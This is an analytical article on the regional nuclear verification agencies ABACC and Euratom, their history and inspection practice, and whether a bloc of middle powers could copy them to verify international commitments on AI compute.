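# Regional nuclear verification agencies (ABACC and Euratom) as models for verifying AI commitments

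## What regional nuclear verification is, and the case for copying it for AI

Regional nuclear verification is the inspection of nuclear material by an agency that a group of states runs for its own territory. Two such agencies operate today. Argentina and Brazil run the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). In the European Union, the European Commission inspects nuclear material under the treaty that founded the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom). Both inspect alongside the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks nuclear material across most of the world.

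Researchers have begun to propose international agreements to limit or monitor advanced AI, and these would need inspectors too. Most proposals assign inspection to a new world body or to the United States and China. ABACC and Euratom could be models for another arrangement, in which a group of smaller powers checks commitments on its own territory with its own staff.

### Commitment, declaration, check, conclusion

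Verification means confirming that parties are following rules they have agreed to, and *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) defines it similarly. It has four steps. A state makes a commitment. It then declares what it has that the commitment covers. Inspectors check the declaration against records, measurements and what they see on site. Finally, the inspectorate draws a conclusion, which other states use to decide whether to keep trusting the arrangement.

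The main nuclear commitment is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), each of which had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. All other members promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons. They also agree to accept safeguards, the measures by which an inspectorate checks that nobody diverts nuclear material from its declared or permitted use. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) explains that, under the standard agreement, safeguards cover all nuclear material in all of a state's peaceful activities, including material the state has failed to declare. Safeguards are lighter in the five nuclear-weapon states, where the IAEA selects facilities from a list each state offers. NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in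 2024* reports that for these five the IAEA drew a conclusion only about the selected facilities.

Much of the declaring and checking is bookkeeping. Material accountancy means keeping a ledger of what enters, leaves and remains at a site, and confirming the ledger by measurement. The operator divides the plant into areas, records every transfer between them and takes stock at intervals. Comparing the books with the stocktaking gives a figure that the IAEA calls material unaccounted for:

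material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock as measured

No plant measures perfectly, so the figure is rarely zero, and inspectors check whether it is larger than measurement error can explain. The IAEA expects an error (one standard deviation) of 0.2 percent at a uranium enrichment plant and 1 percent at a plant that separates plutonium from spent fuel. If a separation plant handles 800 kg of plutonium between stocktakings, 1 percent is 8 kg, which may be enough for a bomb. Inspectors therefore also use seals and cameras, which help to show whether anyone has opened or moved anything between measurements.

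The IAEA defines a *significant quantity* as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. For plutonium, this is 8 kg. For uranium, it depends on enrichment, the share of the isotope uranium-235. The amount is 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (20 percent or more) and 75 kg of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to less than 20 percent.

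A bomb can need less material than the IAEA's "significant quantity", though people often take that figure for the minimum. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that the US Department of Energy works with 4 kg of plutonium, half the IAEA's figure. Moore argues that if the IAEA adopted the lower number, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and it is already short of money. The threshold reflects an inspection budget as well as physics, and an AI inspectorate would face the same trade-off in choosing its threshold.

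Accountancy is good at showing that what a state declared is true (correctness), but much less good at showing that the state left nothing out (completeness). An auditor who counts every barrel in one warehouse learns nothing about a second warehouse across town. IAEA training material links correctness to assurance that declared material has stayed in peaceful use, and completeness to assurance that no undeclared material exists. Until the early 1990s, IAEA inspectors concentrated on declared sites. Then undeclared material and activities came to light in some states that had full safeguards agreements. In 1997 the IAEA adopted the model for the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives it wider information and access so that it can look for undeclared activity.

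Krawec describes three streams of information that the IAEA compares to reach its roughly annual conclusion on each state. The state reports some of the information, inspectors collect some, and the rest comes from news, journal articles, the IAEA's own databases, and whatever governments choose to share about one another, which can include national intelligence. Even with all three streams, the IAEA offers what it calls credible assurance and accepts that absolute assurance is impossible.

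### The two regional agencies

A regional verification agency is a body that a group of states sets up to check commitments within the members' territories, separately from any global inspectorate.

Argentina and Brazil created ABACC through an agreement signed on 18 July 1991, after centuries of competing for prestige and regional dominance. Physics Today's *ABACC to the future* describes it as still the world's only bilateral nuclear safeguards agency. ABACC is responsible for running a common accounting system for all nuclear material in both countries and verifying that none of it goes to weapons. The two governments fund the agency and, by ABACC's own account, must guarantee its independence. It uses peer inspection, in which experts from one state inspect the facilities of another state of similar standing, directly or through a shared agency. Under a further agreement between the two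 states, ABACC and the IAEA, in force since 1994, the IAEA also checks the same material as a global inspectorate.

Euratom is older than ABACC and has always had a broader role. Six European governments founded it by treaty in 1957 to further integration and tackle energy shortages, and it still deals with nuclear research and fuel supply as well as safeguards. It has the same members as the European Union and is subject to the same court. This legal setting allows supranational inspection, in which the European Commission has power over companies in the member states without going through their governments. The IAEA also inspects in these states under an agreement in force since 1977, and since 1992 it and Euratom have shared equipment and scheduled inspections jointly to save effort. Anyone copying Euratom for AI would have to ask how much of this depends on a common court, which a coalition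 spread across several continents would lack.

### Commitments about compute

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI. They measure it in chips or in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps in a training run. Compute resembles nuclear material more than any other ingredient of AI does. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives several reasons: the most capable models need enormous amounts of compute, it sits in large physical installations, and one manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced chips. Data and algorithms, by contrast, are easy to copy and share.

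A compute commitment is a promise about this resource. Two examples show the range:

- A register: each member declares every cluster of AI chips above an agreed size, with its location and the number of chips.
- A cap: each member promises that nobody on its territory will train a model with more than an agreed number of FLOP, say 10^26.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) notes that California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law, already uses that last figure, 10^26 operations, to define a frontier model. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would reach it in about 29 days, and a cluster a tenth as large would take 290 days. If the register covered only the largest clusters, a patient developer could therefore break the cap on a smaller, unregistered one.

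Inspectors could check a register largely by counting, much as they check a plutonium store. Krawec describes a similar system in which data centres would submit an itemised hardware report in confidence, but rates its feasibility as low for now because it depends on an authority able to demand the report. A regional inspectorate could be that authority for its own members. To verify the cap, inspectors would also have to know what the chips had been doing. The UN Scientific Advisory Board outlines one scheme in which developers notify a government or an international body before any very large training run, and the companies that rent out compute confirm the notice before granting access.

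### Who would do the checking

The United States and the Soviet Union relied heavily on national technical means, a state's own intelligence tools such as satellites and signals interception, to monitor their arms treaties. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which contains a full draft treaty, takes a similar approach to AI. The United States and China would lead a coalition and form the first executive council, and the agreement would support both countries' own efforts to verify compliance. Countries without comparable intelligence services would have to take much of the other members' compliance on trust.

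Many of those countries are middle powers, a term scholars have never agreed on. Here it means states with significant economic or technical weight, other than the United States and China. Schwab and colleagues use a slightly different definition, jurisdictions that host no frontier developer. They count France and Canada as boundary cases because Mistral and Cohere train general-purpose models there, though with less compute than the Californian threshold. Across the twenty jurisdictions they studied, only 22 percent of the relevant provisions were binding law, and none outside the EU placed a binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models. A middle-power inspectorate would therefore have few existing commitments to inspect, and its members would have to write the rules as well as the procedures. Schwab and colleagues think such states, acting individually, are poorly placed to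 write treaties that bind the leading laboratories but could do well at building the practical mechanisms around them.

Hardly anyone has looked to the regional agencies as models for verifying AI commitments. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works often use the IAEA as a model, and those interested in arms control draw on treaties such as the ones between Washington and Moscow on intermediate-range and strategic weapons. Hatz's discussion names neither ABACC nor Euratom. Two proposals from mid-2025 use similar models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) draws on the IAEA and the NPT, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats the nuclear and chemical weapons regimes as the strongest precedents.

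No published work appears to propose either regional agency as a model for verifying AI commitments. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) lists the agreement between ABACC, its two member states and the IAEA among its references. *AI Preparedness*, by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, comes closer. It urges Europe to partner with Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and India, and to develop verification infrastructure that it could offer as an international broker. Other work treats AI as a tool for nuclear verification. VeSPoTec's *New Perspectives on Nuclear Verification* suggests ABACC as a testing ground for it, and European Commission scientists have built AI software for Euratom inspectors. In mining policy, CEBRI's *Brazil-Argentina critical minerals cooperation* recommends ABACC as a precedent, but warns that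 the two countries' shared interest in avoiding an arms race has no close equivalent in a trade where they compete for profit. Applying ABACC or Euratom to compute is therefore an inference from nuclear practice, and CEBRI's warning about differing conditions applies to it too.

### The case in six premises

The claim is that a bloc of middle powers could jointly verify commitments about compute without relying on American or Chinese intelligence. It rests on six premises.

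1. Peers can inspect each other through a shared body without sham or quarrel. States of similar standing may be tempted to go easy on one another in the hope of the same treatment, or to turn inspections into a weapon in some other dispute. The shared body has to prevent both.

2. Outsiders will accept its findings. Governments beyond the bloc would have to believe an agency whose money and staff come from the states under inspection.

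3. Inspection can protect secrets and still mean something. Vaynman and Volpe, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, argue that civilian and military AI are so entangled that monitoring would intrude on both military and economic secrets. The premise is that AI inspectors could use managed access, an arrangement that lets them confirm a fact without seeing what a site is entitled to hide.

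4. Inspectors can find undeclared activity without great-power intelligence. This is the problem of completeness. For compute it means finding a cluster that nobody put on the register.

5. Inspectors can account for compute well enough. For a register, their margin of error has to be smaller than the cluster that would matter. Specialists differ on how near the tools are. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, conclude that states could verify many agreements without speculative advances in technology, though some would need major investment in new equipment. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the leading international proposals depend on mechanisms that do not yet exist in a form fit for governance.

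6. Middle powers hold enough compute or leverage for the result to matter. If almost all the training that worries people happens in the United States and China, an excellent inspectorate elsewhere would have little to inspect. Leverage could come from control over something the leading developers need, such as equipment or access to a large market.

The claim as stated needs all six, but the agency might still be useful if one failed. If the fourth failed, it could still confirm that declared clusters matched members' descriptions. If the second failed, members could still reassure one another, which would help neighbours with a history of suspicion.

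## How Argentina and Brazil inspect each other through ABACC

ABACC's record is the main evidence for the first premise, that peers can inspect each other without the inspections becoming a sham or causing disputes. Argentina and Brazil created the agency seventeen years after the first proposal for a shared inspectorate. They rejected other arrangements in that time, for reasons that explain much of ABACC's design.

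### From rival programmes to a common system

In the 1970s and 1980s, Argentina and Brazil developed nuclear technology outside international safeguards. Both worked secretly on enriching uranium and separating plutonium from spent fuel, which can produce material for either reactors or bombs. Neither had joined the NPT, which they considered unfair because it let five states keep their nuclear weapons. *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation* (Mallea, Spektor and Wheeler, 2015) presents the transcript of a 2012 conference where former officials from both countries reviewed declassified documents with historians. Its introduction says that each country's armed forces had plans for a war with the other, and that the CIA, which had feared a nuclear race between them, later reported that neither had a weapons programme.

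*“A Verification Cotton” Between Crystals* (Bandarra, 2025) uses German, Argentine and Brazilian archives to trace the idea of a regional inspectorate to West Germany. In 1974 West Germany was negotiating a deal to supply Brazil with eight reactors and the technology to make their fuel. After India tested a nuclear explosive that May, other governments pressed both parties to accept strict controls. Werner Ungerer, the ambassador who led the West German delegation, suggested a South American organisation modelled on Euratom, to be called SUDATOM. Brazil and Argentina would join first, and other states in the region could follow. Ungerer argued that a local inspectorate would cost less and make sensitive exports easier to defend. The Brazilian negotiators did not take up the idea. In 1976 Brazil and West Germany instead signed a safeguards agreement with the IAEA, covering the plants in their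 joint programme.

Paul Findley, a Republican congressman from Illinois, took a simpler proposal to Buenos Aires and Brasília in 1977. The two states would renounce nuclear explosives and monitor each other's facilities on site, without joining the NPT. Brazilian officials dismissed this as one citizen's initiative, and the Carter administration was also sceptical. Argentina's foreign ministry liked it, partly because it might reassure Canada, an important nuclear supplier that had tightened its terms after the Indian test. Historians differ on how much the proposal mattered. Mallea and colleagues give it a large role because Argentine officials kept urging mutual inspections on Brazil in the following years, and American diplomats eventually came to support the idea. Bandarra thinks it may have influenced later talks, especially on the Argentine side, but considers it unclear how much.

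Neither proposal could get far while the two governments were in dispute over the Paraná River. Brazil was building the Itaipu dam there, and Argentina feared that it would take water from a dam planned downstream. When Brazil's foreign minister recommended nuclear cooperation with Argentina in 1974, President Geisel wrote on the memorandum that it would have to wait until the two countries had resolved "pending issues", Itaipu among them. The two countries settled the dispute in an agreement with Paraguay in October 1979. Seven months later, their military governments signed their first nuclear cooperation agreement.

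The Falklands/Malvinas War of 1982 brought Argentina and Brazil closer. Brazil was officially neutral, but it took over Argentina's consular work in Britain and gave the Argentine navy logistical support. Afterwards, according to Bandarra, military planners in both countries worried less about each other and more about powers from outside the continent. Argentina's dictatorship collapsed in 1983, and Brazil returned to civilian rule in 1985. That May, the Argentine government of Raúl Alfonsín proposed a bilateral system of nuclear control to Brazil, and in November Alfonsín and the Brazilian president, José Sarney, set up a joint working group. According to Physics Today, the group's technical experts met every month, alternating between the two countries.

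The presidents then showed each other some of their most sensitive plants. According to ABACC's chronology, Sarney visited Argentina's enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu in 1987, and Alfonsín visited Brazil's Aramar centre, at Iperó, in 1988. Both sites were products of secret programmes. Resistance from Brazil's armed forces kept Sarney from agreeing to a formal inspection system, so the decision fell to the next two presidents, Carlos Menem in Argentina and Fernando Collor in Brazil. In September 1990 Collor went to a military base in the Amazon and threw a spadeful of lime onto the site intended for a Brazilian nuclear test. In November 1990, according to Nuclear Engineering International, the two presidents approved a common system of accounting and control at Foz do Iguaçu. In July 1991, at Guadalajara in Mexico, they signed the agreement that created ABACC.

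According to NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear threats, the Guadalajara agreement committed Argentina and Brazil to use all their nuclear material and facilities for peaceful purposes only. Each state also promised not to test, make or acquire nuclear weapons, or to let anyone else station them on its territory. Both gave up the right to "peaceful" nuclear explosions for purposes such as digging canals, a right they had long insisted on. The agreement's stated reason was that nobody could technically tell a peaceful device from a military one. This made the inspectors' task much easier, because they look for diversion to any explosive and never have to judge its purpose. This suggests that a cap on training compute would be easier to inspect if it applied to every training run than if it exempted some, such as runs for civilian research.

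### An agency in place of two national inspectorates

Bandarra sorts the proposals of these years into three models.

| Model | Who inspects | Open to other states? | Who favoured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad hoc inspection | Each state's own nuclear commission visits the other's sites | No | Findley in 1977; the visits of the 1980s worked in a similar way |
| Regional verification | A regional organisation on the pattern of Euratom | Yes | West Germany in 1974; Argentina in 1986, when it revived the name SUDATOM |
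| Bilateral verification | A two-state agency, with inspectors from both national commissions | No | Both governments, from 1990 |

ABACC was a late addition to the plan. Experts from the two countries spent about a year drafting the common accounting system, and they expected Brazil's National Nuclear Energy Commission to inspect Argentina's plants and Argentina's National Atomic Energy Commission to inspect Brazil's. Marco Marzo, a Brazilian safeguards expert who later became ABACC's secretary, recalled in an interview that the presidents' wish for a separate organisation surprised the scientists. In the discussions that followed, people saw that under the original plan, the two governments would be in conflict if one country's commission found an anomaly in the other country.

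Anomalies are routine in material accountancy. Suppose Brazilian inspectors at an Argentine fuel plant find a few kilograms less uranium than the ledger shows, most likely because of measurement error. If they worked for Brazil's commission, their report would amount to one government accusing another, and Argentina would be tempted to find something wrong in Brazil. Under ABACC, they report to a secretariat in which half the members are Argentine. The secretariat can resolve the discrepancy with the plant and the national authority before either foreign ministry has to take a position.

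An agency like ABACC cannot keep every dispute away from governments. If one state seriously breaches the 1991 agreement, the other may suspend or end it after notifying the heads of the United Nations and the Organization of American States. ABACC cannot impose penalties itself. It is useful as a buffer in doubtful cases, which are far more common than proven violations and could do great damage if governments handled them badly.

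Bernardino Campos, a former Brazilian naval officer and safeguards expert, compared ABACC to cotton placed between two crystals, which are hard but would break if they knocked together. Bandarra reports that those involved also applied the image to the two countries' relations with the IAEA. Brazil distrusted international inspectors and worried about industrial espionage. ABACC, which the two states had built and staffed themselves, would know their programmes in detail and deal with the IAEA on their behalf, although the national commissions still had direct contact with the IAEA.

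Argentina and Brazil hesitated to copy Euratom by handing everything to a single regional organisation, and they kept their national commissions, which supply and train the inspectors. ABACC officials told Physics Today that this was a real difference from Euratom, which does not answer to national nuclear authorities. ABACC therefore depends on cooperation from the bodies whose work it checks. A coalition of middle powers would probably find this arrangement easier to accept than a supranational inspectorate, since each member could keep its own regulator and lend some of its staff to the shared agency.

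### Commission, secretariat and borrowed inspectors

Neither state can exempt a military programme from the common system. ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) describes the roles of the three groups who run the system.

A commission with two members from each country governs ABACC. In 2022, according to Physics Today, each country had one member from its foreign ministry and one from its nuclear authority. The commission sets guidelines for the secretariat, supervises its work and appoints the inspectors. Neither country has a majority, so neither can direct the agency alone, and either could presumably stall a decision it disliked.

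The secretariat, which does the daily work, has six Argentine and six Brazilian members. The two most senior, one from each country, swap the posts of secretary and deputy secretary every year. Pairs of officers, also one from each country, handle the main technical jobs, which are planning and evaluation, operations, accounting, and equipment upkeep. An officer who wanted to bias a finding in their own country's favour would therefore need the help of a colleague from the other country.

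Argentina and Brazil each nominate inspectors, who check facilities in the other country. Most of the time the inspectors work at their ordinary jobs in the nuclear industry. ABACC calls them up for particular missions, during which they work for its secretariat. In 2024 the secretariat used 27 of its 53 Brazilian inspectors and 28 of its 47 Argentines.

Because ABACC borrows its inspectors from the two countries' nuclear industries, they know the machinery. Sonia Fernández Moreno, an Argentine who was then one of ABACC's two directors of planning and evaluation, told Physics Today in 2014 that IAEA inspectors, by contrast, may not know a given technology in detail. ABACC presents its inspectors' industry jobs as an advantage, but the arrangement also has a weakness, since people from a small industry are inspecting counterparts who will later inspect them. An AI inspectorate that borrowed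 engineers from data-centre companies would gain the same kind of expertise, but those engineers might also be inspecting a commercial rival. This is less of a worry for ABACC because both countries' nuclear sectors are largely state-run.

ABACC handles laboratory analysis in a similar way. It cannot afford its own laboratories, so it uses those in the two countries, and a sample taken in Brazil may go to Argentina for analysis, or the reverse. The agency's budget was about $5 million a year, according to a 2018 statement, and the two countries share it equally. That is about $67,000 for each of 75 facilities. The figure is low in good part because ABACC borrows inspectors and shares laboratories, and their full cost does not appear in its accounts.

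According to ABACC's figures for 2025, the system covered 75 facilities in the two countries. Those facilities held nuclear material equal to 4,780 significant quantities, 125 more than a year earlier. The agency carried out 119 inspections that year, drawing on a pool of 98 inspectors. It also had 45 surveillance cameras in place and collected 45 samples.

### One inspection, from declaration to conclusion

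For a plant in Argentina that makes reactor fuel, Argentina sends ABACC accounting reports based on the operator's ledger. ABACC processed 579 such reports from the two countries in 2024. It also holds information about the plant's design, which inspectors check on separate visits because a count of the material means little if some can leave through an undisclosed exit. They made 61 of these visits that year.

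The secretariat draws up an annual plan of inspections and calls in Brazilian inspectors for the Argentine plant. It coordinates the visit with the IAEA, whose inspectors normally come as well. How much warning the operator gets depends on the type of inspection. In 2024, 48 of ABACC's 112 inspections verified a full stocktaking, for which the operator has to prepare. Another 47 were interim or short-notice inspections, some of them at random times, and 17 were unannounced, 15 of them in Brazil. Random timing matters at a fuel plant because material keeps moving, and an operator who knows the date of the next visit could put borrowed or missing material back in time.

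At the plant, the inspectors compare the operator's records with the reports that Argentina has sent. ABACC and the IAEA used to do these audits separately, but they now share software that ABACC developed. The inspectors then weigh containers of uranium and use portable instruments to get a quick reading of the contents without opening them. ABACC made 1,581 of these measurements in 2024. The inspectors also take small samples from a few containers for a laboratory, which measures more precisely how much uranium each sample contains and how much of that is uranium-235. They may also wipe surfaces for stray particles, since particles of highly enriched uranium would be hard to explain at a plant that declares none.

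Before they leave, the inspectors put seals on material that should stay where it is. ABACC applied 1,265 seals in 2024. There were 80 surveillance cameras in the two countries at the end of that year, 47 of which belonged to ABACC, and the IAEA can use them too. At several power stations the equipment sends regular signals about its own condition to headquarters, so that staff can repair a fault before it leaves a gap in the record. If there is a gap, inspectors may have to measure everything again.

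Back in Rio de Janeiro, the secretariat compares the books, measurements, laboratory results and camera records. It then uses these and the results from every other site to judge each country's compliance for the year. In its report for 2024, it found no evidence that either had broken its commitments. The secretary's foreword goes further, stating that both countries had complied with all the terms of the agreement. That wording implies that their declarations were complete as well as correct, but inspections of declared sites cannot establish completeness on their own.

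Spent fuel takes more effort to verify. Between April and September 2024, Brazil moved used fuel from its Angra 2 reactor into dry storage. Spent fuel contains plutonium, and the seals and cameras at its old location no longer protect it during the move. ABACC kept inspectors there almost continuously and used automatic monitors for part of the work. This was the main reason Brazil accounted for 387 of that year's 543 inspector-days, an average of about 15 for each of its 25 facilities. Argentina, which has twice as many facilities, averaged about 3 for each. The same rules have placed a heavier burden on Brazil, and both states have accepted this. The gap could be far wider in a bloc with one or two large computing powers and many small ones.

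New techniques have taken a long time to reach the inspectors. ABACC developed a safer way to sample uranium hexafluoride, the gas that enrichment plants process. It traps the gas in alumina pellets, whereas the usual method collects the gas itself. Luers, in *Nuclear Verification in the South American Cone*, describes the pellets as less radioactive in transport and free of the risk of a uranium leak. An American standards body certified the method in 2019, and ABACC first used it in a routine inspection in 2024. The agency was still seeking IAEA approval for routine use. This fairly simple sampling kit took five years to get from certification to the field, so any inspectorate that plans to rely on new devices inside AI chips should expect to wait for them too.

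### Could two friendly states collude?

Luers describes ABACC's principle as "neighbour-watching neighbour", which works best if each neighbour wants to catch the other cheating. In the 1980s, some observers in the United States and Western Europe feared that Argentina and Brazil were instead getting close enough to build a bomb together. The fear proved unfounded, but it was reasonable because the two governments shared a grievance against the NPT and both wanted to protect their programmes from outside pressure.

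In small-scale collusion, inspectors would go easy on a plant because they expect the same treatment at home. ABACC makes this harder because the secretariat chooses from a pool of about fifty inspectors on each side, so a plant manager cannot count on getting a lenient one. Other people handle the laboratory results and camera records, and both Argentine and Brazilian officers see the file. A lenient inspector could overlook a sloppy ledger, but hiding missing material would require several people in both countries to take part and keep quiet.

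ABACC has no internal defence against collusion between the two governments, which appoint its commissioners, nominate its inspectors and pay its bills. Self-interest is part of what has restrained them, since a state that helped the other hide a bomb would then have a nuclear-armed neighbour. The IAEA also restrains them by inspecting the same material. Peer inspection can reassure Argentina and Brazil about each other, but reassuring other countries requires inspectors who are independent of both.

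A larger bloc would have some protection against collusion that ABACC lacks. If Argentina and Brazil colluded, there would be no other member to object. An agency with ten members could send inspection teams drawn from three countries and change the mix each time, so that no two governments could arrange to trade favours on their own. This is an inference, because ABACC has never had a third member. Mixed teams would also not help if all ten members shared an interest, such as hiding a joint computing project from Washington or Beijing.

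The record better supports the other half of the premise, that inspection need not cause a quarrel. ABACC has worked through more than three decades of changing governments, including years when the two presidents were openly hostile to each other. It completed its full inspection plan in 2020, during the pandemic, and again in 2024. CEBRI attributes this durability to symmetrical verification, continuity among technical staff, a shared interest in avoiding an arms race, and insulation from the foreign ministries. Foreign-ministry officials have held half the seats on the commission, so the last point needs some qualification, though they seem to have left the technical work alone.

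How well the buffer would work in a real crisis is less clear. ABACC has shown that two states can inspect each other for decades without falling out while the findings are good. Its founders also designed it to handle bad findings, but neither Bandarra's history nor ABACC's 2024 report describes a case in which the agency found serious evidence against one of its members.

### Whether trust came before inspection

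The dates suggest that Argentina and Brazil went from rivals to partners more gradually than ABACC's admirers often imply. Most of the political work was done before the agency's first inspections. By then, the two countries had settled the dispute over the dams, signed a nuclear cooperation agreement, taken the same side in a war and opened their enrichment plants to each other's presidents. Nuclear Engineering International reports that they had also exchanged declarations of their nuclear inventories.

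Mallea and colleagues go further and argue that the two sides had never been as frightened of each other as outsiders supposed. Nuclear scientists on both sides got on well, and each military understood the other's priorities. Both governments were weak at the end of the 1970s, with failing economies and, in Argentina's case, the prospect of a war with Chile. Both saw American pressure on their nuclear programmes as a more urgent problem than the threat from each other. Cooperation began under dictators, before the two economies depended much on each other, and was partly driven by shared resentment of the great powers. This suggests that countries don't have to be close democratic allies to set up such a scheme.

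But the nuclear relationship was often tense, and each government had doubts about what the other was hiding. The Wilson Center, which co-published the transcript of a 2012 conference of former officials, lists three successive crises: the Itaipu dam, Argentina's announcement that it could enrich uranium, and the discovery of shafts at Cachimbo, the Brazilian test site. In its account, Sarney and Alfonsín then took a "leap of faith" and decided to trust each other. Mallea and colleagues found that the officials at the conference tended to remember cooperation as smoother than the documents show. Both countries benefit from a story of unbroken success because it helps them resist more intrusive inspection from outside.

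The two accounts fit together if verification is a matter of degree. A presidential tour of an enrichment plant can't account for its nuclear material, but it shows that the plant exists and roughly how large it is, and the host gives something up by allowing it. Each disclosure made the next one safer to offer. Argentina and Brazil had to trust each other before they would accept a permanent inspectorate, and much of that trust came from looser kinds of inspection. ABACC probably made the result last, so that it no longer depended on a good relationship between two presidents.

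Mallea and colleagues report that the US government also supported, and sometimes paid for, joint training of Argentine and Brazilian experts in accounting for and monitoring nuclear material. Marzo recalled that the people who negotiated the common system already knew one another from a training course. The claim that middle powers could do without American intelligence is narrower than a claim that they could do without American help. Still, American help contributed to ABACC, the purest example of two regional powers inspecting each other.

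### Exporting the model

No other pair of states has copied ABACC. In the 2014 interview reported by Physics Today, its two directors of planning and evaluation named three conditions that had made it possible:

- technical alignment, meaning that the two countries had built compatible systems of nuclear accounting;
- confidence between their political and military leaders;
- a willingness on both sides to accept an inspectorate, which is stricter than a simple promise.

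The directors disagreed about how often these conditions might recur. Orpet Peixoto, the Brazilian, expected that within about thirty years the IAEA would have too much to do and need regional help. He thought parts of the ABACC system could work even in the Middle East, though he admitted differences in trust or nuclear status would make it difficult. Fernández was more doubtful. She said confidence grew first among engineers and technicians in the two countries and then spread to their leaders, and she saw no other region with that history. Both agreed that states prefer to join a nuclear-weapon-free zone, which requires less of them. At the time of the article, 114 countries belonged to such zones, compared with two in ABACC.

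Korea shows what can happen without these conditions. In December 1991, the month the Guadalajara agreement came into force, North and South Korea agreed on a joint declaration to keep nuclear weapons off the peninsula. Its terms were stricter than those of the South American agreement, since they also banned enrichment and the separation of plutonium. To verify compliance, each side would inspect sites that it chose and the other side accepted. A joint commission met through 1992 to work out the procedures. South Korea wanted the right to inspect suspect sites at short notice, including military ones. North Korea refused and demanded access to American bases in the South. The talks broke down in early 1993 before any inspections had taken place, and in March the North announced that it would leave the NPT.

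The two Koreas made the political promise first and left the inspection rules for later, whereas Argentine and Brazilian experts had a common accounting system ready when their presidents decided to create an agency. The Korean plan also relied on the two governments inspecting each other directly, the arrangement that Argentina and Brazil had abandoned, and it let each side veto what the other could see. These choices only partly explain the failure. The two Koreas had never signed a peace treaty, and South Korea had American troops on its soil, so an independent agency would probably have failed there too.

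The historian Christopher Dunlap suggests in Physics Today that balance between rivals matters. Argentina and Brazil had reached about the same stage of nuclear development, and each had an enrichment plant to protect and wanted to see the other's. In Korea and the Middle East today, one side has nuclear weapons and its rival does not, so mutual inspection would have very different consequences for each. Dunlap wonders whether India and Pakistan, which both have nuclear weapons, might be better candidates, though he sees little sign that they want inspectors.

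A group such as Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea would start with more political confidence than Argentina and Brazil had in 1985, but it lacks the technical groundwork. These countries have no common way to count AI chips or record what the chips do, and no working group has been meeting every month to devise one. The experience of the South American experts suggests starting with a shared ledger and some reciprocal visits before anyone drafts a treaty. Motive may be the harder problem. Argentina and Brazil looked closely because each had reason to worry about what the other might build. Canada has no such worry about Japanese data centres, and inspectors who expect to find nothing, in a country that nobody at home fears, may not look very hard.

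## How Euratom inspects companies inside its member states

Euratom's inspectors are career officials of the European Commission whose full-time job is checking companies' uranium. They can inspect a Dutch enrichment plant thoroughly without fearing that the Netherlands will build a bomb. Euratom therefore depends less than ABACC does on neighbours who distrust each other, but it requires member states to give up more sovereignty than Argentina and Brazil were willing to.

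Under Euratom's supranational inspection system, companies answer directly to the European Commission. A German fuel manufacturer, for example, sends its nuclear material accounts to the Commission, lets the Commission's inspectors in, and risks a penalty if the accounts are wrong. The German government receives copies and may send an escort, but it cannot stop the visit. In the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 114* (2026), Anne-Friederike Mildenstein considers the Commission's powers unique at the international level. She thinks that employing inspectors directly gives them the greatest possible independence from member states. Mildenstein is a legal officer at the Commission, but the legal texts support most of her view.

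| | ABACC | Euratom |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports to the agency | National authorities, using the operators' ledgers | Operators, who also notify their own government |
| Who inspects | Experts from the other country, called up for each mission | The Commission's own staff |
| Who does the laboratory work | Laboratories in the two countries | Mainly the Commission's own research service |
| What follows a breach | The other state may suspend or end the agreement | The Commission can sanction the company or take the state to court |

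Euratom, the larger of the two agencies, can afford its own laboratories. At La Hague in France, where the company Orano separates plutonium from spent fuel, the Commission's research service runs a laboratory inside the plant. Euratom (2025) marked the laboratory's 25th year by praising its independent measurements. According to the Euratom Supply Agency's *ESA Annual Report 2024* (2025), the research service also ran 12 training courses for Euratom and IAEA inspectors in 2024.

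### Checking material against its declared use

The rules are in Articles 77 to 85 of the Euratom Treaty, published in the European Union's *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016). Article 77 requires the Commission to satisfy itself that nobody diverts nuclear materials "from their intended uses as declared by the users" and that users respect any conditions the Community has accepted in agreements with outside countries or international organisations.

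The first duty, under Article 77, requires users to do what they declared, whatever that was. It does not ban weapons, so France can belong to Euratom and have nuclear weapons. Material that its armed forces are working on falls outside the system. The other 26 members are bound not to build weapons by the NPT, a separate treaty. Mildenstein concludes that the safeguards chapter has an economic purpose more than a non-proliferation one, although it serves both.

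A bloc of middle powers could adopt this idea before agreeing on any limit. Members might disagree for years about how large a training run is too large, yet immediately agree that a data centre should be used only as its owner declares. This is an inference from the nuclear rule. The weakness of a declared-use rule is that a company that truthfully declared a dangerous project would be in full compliance. Other members would know about the project but would need a separate agreement to stop it.

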